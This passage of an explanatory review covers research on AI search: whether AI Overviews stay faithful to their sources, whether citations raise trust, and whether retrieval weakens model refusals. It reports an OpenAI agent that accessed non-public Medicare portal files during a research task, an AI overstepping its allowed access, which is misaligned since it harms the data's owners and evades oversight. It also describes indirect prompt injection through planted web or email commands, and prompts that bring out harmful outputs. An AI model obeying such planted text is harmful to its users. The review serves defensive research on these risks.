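Xu and colleagues studied how often Google's AI Overviews, the summaries placed above its search results, depart from the pages they cite. Laboratory tests of how a model handles a bad document don't measure this. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches, and 7,583 of them produced an Overview. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, divided the Overviews into individual claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its Overview cited.

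| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A page states it directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| The pages support it loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., a time one page gave for 2025 |
| The pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |
| A page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, when it only loops around it |
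| No page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Overviews averaged about 13 claims each, so 58% of them had at least one claim that their sources didn't support.

An unsupported claim can still be true. AXS, for example, may well have sold Coachella tickets. The 11.0% probably overstates how many claims were unsupported, because the researchers didn't collect social media pages and so couldn't check claims against them. If social media supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited it, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts were also wrongly counted as unsupported, because the figures on the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

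In another respect the test was lenient, because a claim passed if any cited page supported it. HalluHard, which found much higher rates of unsupported claims, used harder questions and checked each claim against the source cited for it.

The automatic checker seems to have been reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They confirmed all 60 verdicts that a claim was contradicted, disputed or missing.

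Xu and colleagues had no human baseline, so their study can't show whether a careful writer's citations would do better on the same test. They compared Overviews with ordinary search results only on the credibility of the websites, on a scale from 0 to 1. The websites cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, and those on the first page of results averaged 0.611. But many people look only at the top of the page, and the first three results were slightly more credible than the Overviews' sources (0.753 against 0.736). Better sources wouldn't necessarily make Overviews more accurate to those sources, because the researchers found little relationship between the quality of the sources and how faithfully an Overview followed them.

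### News citations and planted falsehoods

In an older test, published in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles. The tools had to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, a task that ordinary search does well. They often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining, and some invented links. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones.

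The Tow Center chose only excerpts for which Google listed the original article in its first three results. The articles were therefore easy to find, but Google's success on these excerpts isn't a fair measure of its accuracy, because the researchers left out any on which it failed.

The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, made a better comparison and got a different result. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda and were less likely than search engines to spread it uncritically. The summaries above search results did worse.

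*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports the results of a test that used 30 questions based on false stories promoted by China, Iran and Russia between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected that premise.

| | Responses or pages | What counted as a failure | Failures |
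|---|---|---|---|
| Six chatbots | 180 | The answer didn't challenge the false story | 12 (7%) |
| Four search engines | 120 | The relevant links on the first page gave only false information | 18 (15%) |

The two definitions aren't equivalent. A page of search results passed if it had one accurate link among several false ones, even though a reader might click on a false one. A stricter rule for search engines would have made the chatbots' lead larger. But the test had only 30 questions, all about propaganda, so it doesn't show that chatbots are more accurate than search engines in general.

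The 62 AI summaries debunked most of the false stories but failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers NPR had marked as failures still gave useful context and links.

The chatbots' success may depend on the work of fact-checkers. Abu-Fadel describes separate research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. The chatbots in NPR's test also made attribution errors. Meta AI credited a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine.

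### How often readers open the sources

Anyone who looks for the article can easily discover the false attribution to *Le Point*, but few people seem to look. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes a study of 900 US adults who shared their browsing data. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits and in 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

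The searches that produce an Overview may differ from those that don't, so these figures can't show that Overviews cause people to click less. Agarwal and Sen, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, tested for a causal effect in a field experiment with more than 1,000 users. They report that AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by about 39.8% without making users more satisfied with their searches.

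Together with the audit by Xu and colleagues, the browsing data suggest that readers could rarely catch an error. In 1,000 visits to pages with an Overview, about 580 of the Overviews would contain an unsupported claim, and readers would open a cited source about ten times. These estimates are rough because the two studies cover different searches and the audit looked only at trending ones.

Readers may have good reason not to check sources if a wrong answer would matter little, for example if they only want to know when the Oscars end. But people also rarely check when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students checked ChatGPT's references most often, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about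 12%. The study is very small, and the students may have relied on what they already knew.

Citations can be useful even when most readers ignore them. Journalists and researchers can use them to audit a product, as Xu and colleagues did, and a single reader who finds an error can report it. This protects later readers if the company fixes the fault, but it doesn't help those who have already believed the answer.

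### Whether wrong citations still raise trust

A citation can make an answer look reliable even if nobody opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations got random links taken from other people's questions instead of relevant ones.

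People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, so people noticed some of the irrelevant ones. But they checked citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had them. People who checked gave lower ratings, which could be because they already distrusted the answer or because checking lowered their trust.

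Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people representative of US adults. They showed participants answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as inflation and vaccines, and randomly varied how the answers looked. Adding reference links increased trust and made participants more willing to share the answer. Invalid links, including broken and invented ones, had the same effect as valid links.

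The two studies may have reached different results because they used different kinds of bad citation. Readers can often spot a link to a page about an unrelated question from its address alone, but an invented reference on the right subject looks normal until someone opens it. Language models are more likely to invent a plausible reference than to link to an unrelated page, so Li and Aral's result is probably the better guide to real products.

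In both experiments, the researchers changed the citations and left the answer alone. The results therefore show that both good and bad citations raise trust, but they don't show whether bad citations make people believe false answers. Links also had a benefit in Li and Aral's experiment, where people who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the results.

### Quotations, automatic checks and warnings

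One remedy is to show the supporting passage next to the claim, so that readers don't have to open the page. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study consistently hovered over references more often than they clicked them, which suggests that more people would read a short preview than a whole source. But GopherCite's results showed that even a genuine quotation can support a false answer.

Another remedy is to have software check the answer before anyone reads it. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested this on answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked passages that the source doesn't support. One program flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as suspicious. A second split those answers into single claims and checked each one against the source. The system then deleted each unsupported claim, replaced it with a sentence from the source or rewrote it. In the example about the prison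 term, deletion removed the whole sentence, including the correct figure of 15 years, while rewriting removed only the arrest date.

Three language models then judged how many of the 916 answers still contained unsupported material.

| Repair | Claims kept | Faulty answers, Qwen | Faulty answers, Llama | Faulty answers, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
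| Replace it with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite it | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

According to all three judges, every repair helped and deletion helped most, but their estimates of how much differed greatly. The judges were also too strict, finding unsupported material in more of the original answers than the 81% in which people had found it. The ranking of the repairs is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

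The system also edited 83.5% of the answers in which people had found nothing wrong, because its checker flagged many supported claims. On answers that people had marked, the checker caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Replacing a claim could also make an answer worse. In one restaurant description, the system replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a complaint about the menu.

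Better checkers could reduce this damage. The checker Xu and colleagues used did not wrongly flag any of the 60 cases that people reviewed, although its task was different and the sample was small. Automatic checks compare an answer only with its sources, so they would still pass a faithful summary of a false page.

An interface can also show where the model is unsure. Li and Aral tested this by colouring low-confidence text orange and, in one version, high-confidence text green. Both versions made people trust the answer less and made them less willing to share it. People also clicked on fewer results and spent less time on them, so their doubt did not lead them to check more.

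Lower trust is useful only if readers lose more trust in false answers than in true ones. A warning that lowers trust in both equally may prevent some mistakes, but it also makes people reject information they could have used. To find out whether highlighting helps people spot errors, researchers would have to apply it to both kinds of answer and compare how much trust falls for each.

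## Whether outside connections weaken alignment

An outside connection could also make a model more likely to give harmful help. Developers mostly teach models to refuse harmful requests in conversations without documents or tools. A connected model's prompt, however, may contain thousands of words that neither the developer nor the user wrote, possibly including text from an attacker, and its tools let it act on what it reads. If refusals depend on the conditions in which the model learned them, the connections that reduce hallucination could weaken alignment.

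### Why a rare behaviour can return

The most general argument comes from Wolf and colleagues, whom the 2023 survey cited on alignment. They treat a model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text. P₋ is the text's probability under the badly behaved part, P₊ is its probability under the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the badly behaved part before the model reads a prompt. Alignment training makes α small, but a prompt that resembles what the badly behaved part would write gives that part more weight in whatever the model writes next.

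Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 148 times as likely under the badly behaved part as under the other. That part's weight rises to 2% after two sentences, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough to bring out the bad behaviour:

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

β is the least that a sentence adds, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the badly behaved part. It is 5 in this example, because e⁵ is about 148. ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that part's, on a scale from −1 to 1. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. Training that made α a thousand times smaller would add only 1.4 sentences.

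The proof assumes that the badly behaved part stays bad whatever the prompt and stays distinguishable from the other part however long the text becomes. It also assumes that every sentence has a true score for good or bad behaviour, and it covers only the next sentence the model writes. The prompt in the proof comes from the badly behaved part, which nobody can extract from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used its text to prompt the normal chat version. The normal version lost its alignment within a few sentences, close to the three the theory predicted. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

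The theorem matters for connected models because retrieved pages and earlier turns of a conversation become part of the prompt. In a conversation, the model's own refusals favour the well-behaved part, so a hostile user needs more text in total but can still succeed. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary retrieved text makes a model misbehave, because text of any length has to favour the badly behaved part to do that. A page about gardening should change little, and a page that warns against a crime should, if anything, favour the well-behaved part.

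Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study a different limit. They ask how much training can raise a model's average reward for a given drift from its original behaviour, the trade-off that the penalty in RLHF controls. The gain from ideal training is:

λ × [KL(base‖aligned) + KL(aligned‖base)]

λ is the strength of the penalty, and KL measures how far one model's probabilities are from the other's, which depends on the direction of the comparison. In tests on safety and summarising, picking the highest-scoring of several answers came close to the limit, while three common training methods fell well short. Better training could therefore achieve more without extra drift, but the result doesn't cover what a prompt might bring out later.

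It does support one of the assumptions behind the earlier theorem. The ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. If a harmful answer scores one point less than a safe one and λ is 0.1, training divides its odds relative to the safe answer by about 22,000, which makes it very rare but never impossible. Picking the best of 64 answers doesn't remove the problem either. By Wolf and colleagues' formula for that method, it lengthens the prompt in the example above by less than one sentence.

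### Harmful answers from harmless documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether ordinary documents weaken refusals. The researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and used another model to judge whether each answer was unsafe. Eight of the 11 gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs. The researchers found harmful answers in the paragraphs themselves for only 5.3% of the questions.

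| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, harmless documents | Unsafe answers, harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. For example, one used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, models added harmful details from their training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. Gemma's low rate is misleading because it was bad at using documents and refused 22% of a set of harmless questions.

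The models received different instructions with and without documents, so the instruction to answer from documents may have weakened refusals more than the text of the documents did. An and colleagues also counted a document as harmful only if two judging models agreed, so they may have missed some harmful ones. Most of the hostile prompts they had developed against Llama 3 without documents failed once they added documents, so retrieval didn't make every attack easier.

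*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could choose whether to search. GPT-4o-mini refused 75% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and about 60% with the web. Bias also increased. Gemma 3 4B's score on a stereotyping test fell from 4.83 out of 5 to 2.22 with Wikipedia. In another experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a single document caused most of the change, and better search made little difference. Retrieval had no significant effect on the safety of replies to 250 harmless prompts.

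Yu and colleagues conclude that safety instructions fail to prevent the decline, but in their results the instructions reversed most of it for GPT-4o-mini. On the same harmful requests, the model's safety score fell from 4.59 out of 5 to between 4.00 and 4.10 with retrieval, then rose to 4.46 when it was also instructed to consider ethics. The instructions helped some of the smaller models much less.

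### Tests from 2026

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) examines which kinds of document cause the problem. The researchers asked five small open models 346 harmful questions based on Wikipedia articles. They chose the documents directly so that the results did not depend on the quality of a search engine. The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful answer.

| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
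|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model gave harmful answers far more often when the documents contained them. Documents on the same topic without the answer lowered the rate in three models and raised it slightly in two. On a separate rating of how harmful the answers were, only Qwen showed a clear rise with these documents. These results only partly support the earlier finding about harmless documents. Random documents gave the lowest rates, so a long prompt alone doesn't seem to weaken refusals. But in those cases the models often replied only that the information was missing, which is weaker protection than refusing because the request is harmful.

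In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found a larger effect when the model fetched a page itself. They added a real web page's address to each harmful request and told the model to base its answer on the page. Across eight open models, the share of harmful answers rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. They also scored each answer from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full help with the harmful request.

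| What the model fetched | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |
| A relevant page that opposed the harmful act | 2.25 |
| Relevant pages of all kinds | 2.66 |

The third row doesn't fit the simplest reading of the theorem, in which a page that opposes a harmful act should favour good behaviour. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page activates related knowledge the model already has. For example, Qwen2.5 14B refused to write a bomb threat until it fetched a page about evacuating a building in an emergency. Masking words specific to the subject restored refusals.

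The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Four of the eight models that Nawal and colleagues tested were versions of Qwen2.5, the family that also stood out in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results. Gemma's score did not rise with opposing pages, and Llama's rise was small enough to be due to chance. Among commercial models, opposing pages raised the score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two versions of Gemini.

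*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a later paper by the same team, tested some newer models. Each harmful request came with the address of a page that would directly help with it. The model could refuse immediately, or fetch the page and then decide how to respond. These are the results for some of the models on English requests.

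| Model | Fetched the page | Harmful answers after fetching | Both, of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.2% | 77.3% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 32.1% | 34.7% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.1% | 77.2% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2% | 21.4% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 44.4% | 9% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The newer Qwen model did much better than the older one, though it is also larger. The two Claude models had similar combined rates, because Haiku 4.5 fetched fewer pages but gave harmful answers more often after fetching one. The experiment didn't test the models without a page, so it can't show how much retrieval contributed. The leading systems of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these models and may behave differently.

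### Planted instructions and real actions

In all these tests, the harmful request came from the user. A connected model can also act against a user who has asked for nothing harmful. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Labels usually mark where each begins, but the model follows them only because it was trained to. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone plants a command in a web page or an email, and the model may carry it out while working on an ordinary task.

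A low failure rate for a single attack can be misleading because an attacker can try many times. If each planted command has an independent 1% chance of working, an agent that reads 100 pages containing one has a 63% chance of obeying at least once. A 1% failure rate might be acceptable for an agent that reads only a company's own manuals, but not for one that reads thousands of emails from strangers.

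The damage depends on what the model can do. If a model only writes text, a person may notice an error before acting on it. An agent with access to accounts, files or other computers can cause harm before anyone reads its output. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to data on Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 while working on a health research task. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files.

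OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’…* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays and worries within the Australian government. The incident shows that a connected agent can turn a research task into a security breach, which a model without tools could not have done. It isn't evidence that something the agent read had weakened its alignment.

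An agent's own notes can also lead it to act unsafely. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines agents that save and reuse their experience of past tasks. For example, notes on how to light something may be harmless in general but lead to a dangerous action in a home. Because such notes describe what to do, they can override the agent's caution in a sensitive situation.

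### What the defences achieve and what they cost

Developers can train a model to search safely. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model for answering ordinary questions correctly, replying safely and usefully to harmful requests, and writing safe search queries.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests | Right answers, TriviaQA |
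|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
| Search, no extra training | 29.1% | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| Search, trained only for right answers | 32.4% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| Search, trained for right answers and safety | 2.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% |

The safety training removed more than 90% of the harmful answers without lowering accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. However, the model's safe replies to disguised requests became less helpful, falling from 2.88 to 2.16 on a four-point scale. TriviaQA also doesn't test whether the model now refuses legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, such as drugs or crime. The training worked less well on a version with 3 billion parameters, which still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the disguised requests. Larger models may need it less, since adding search to Qwen2.5 14B raised the rate of harmful answers to direct requests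 only from 10.5% to 11.8%.

*COMPASS* (2026) describes another training method that improved safety. The method had the highest average accuracy of those compared, though one other method scored slightly higher on two tests. The paper also explains that screening searches individually can fail because someone can split a harmful goal into searches that each look harmless.

Filtering the documents helped much less than training. When Zhan and colleagues removed unsafe documents from the results of the model trained only for right answers, harmful answers to direct requests fell only from 32.4% to 31.7%. Nawal and colleagues had more success filtering the finished answers, which left only 5.1% harmful, but the filter had a false-positive rate of 21–25%, which would be very annoying in an everyday assistant. They also had the model fetch the page before it saw the harmful request. This lowered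 the average harm score from 2.66 to 2.44 without making the model worse at general knowledge questions, but the score was still well above the 1.80 without a page.

Planted instructions need other defences. Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's rules come first, the user's requests second, and text from a web page has no authority of its own. This should make failures rarer, but like other alignment training it can't guarantee that they won't happen. It could also make the model less useful, because people sometimes want it to follow instructions in a document, such as installation steps in a manual. The improvement from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.5 isn't evidence about this problem, since a model can refuse harmful requests from users and still obey a command on a web page.

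Limits on permissions don't depend on the model's judgement. If an agent can read a mailbox but can't send anything, a planted command can't make it forward private messages. However, the agent also can't send the messages its user wants. Similarly, blocking OpenAI's agent from the Medicare portal would have protected the non-public files, but also cut the agent off from public statistics that may have been useful for its research.

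A less restrictive option is to have the agent ask a person before doing something hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting a file. This works only if the person reads the request carefully. Since people rarely open the sources cited in AI answers, they may also approve frequent requests without much thought. Asking only about important actions would reduce the number of requests, but if the agent decides which actions are important, it may fail to ask about the ones it has misjudged. If the developer writes fixed rules, they will sometimes interrupt harmless work and miss dangers that nobody anticipated.
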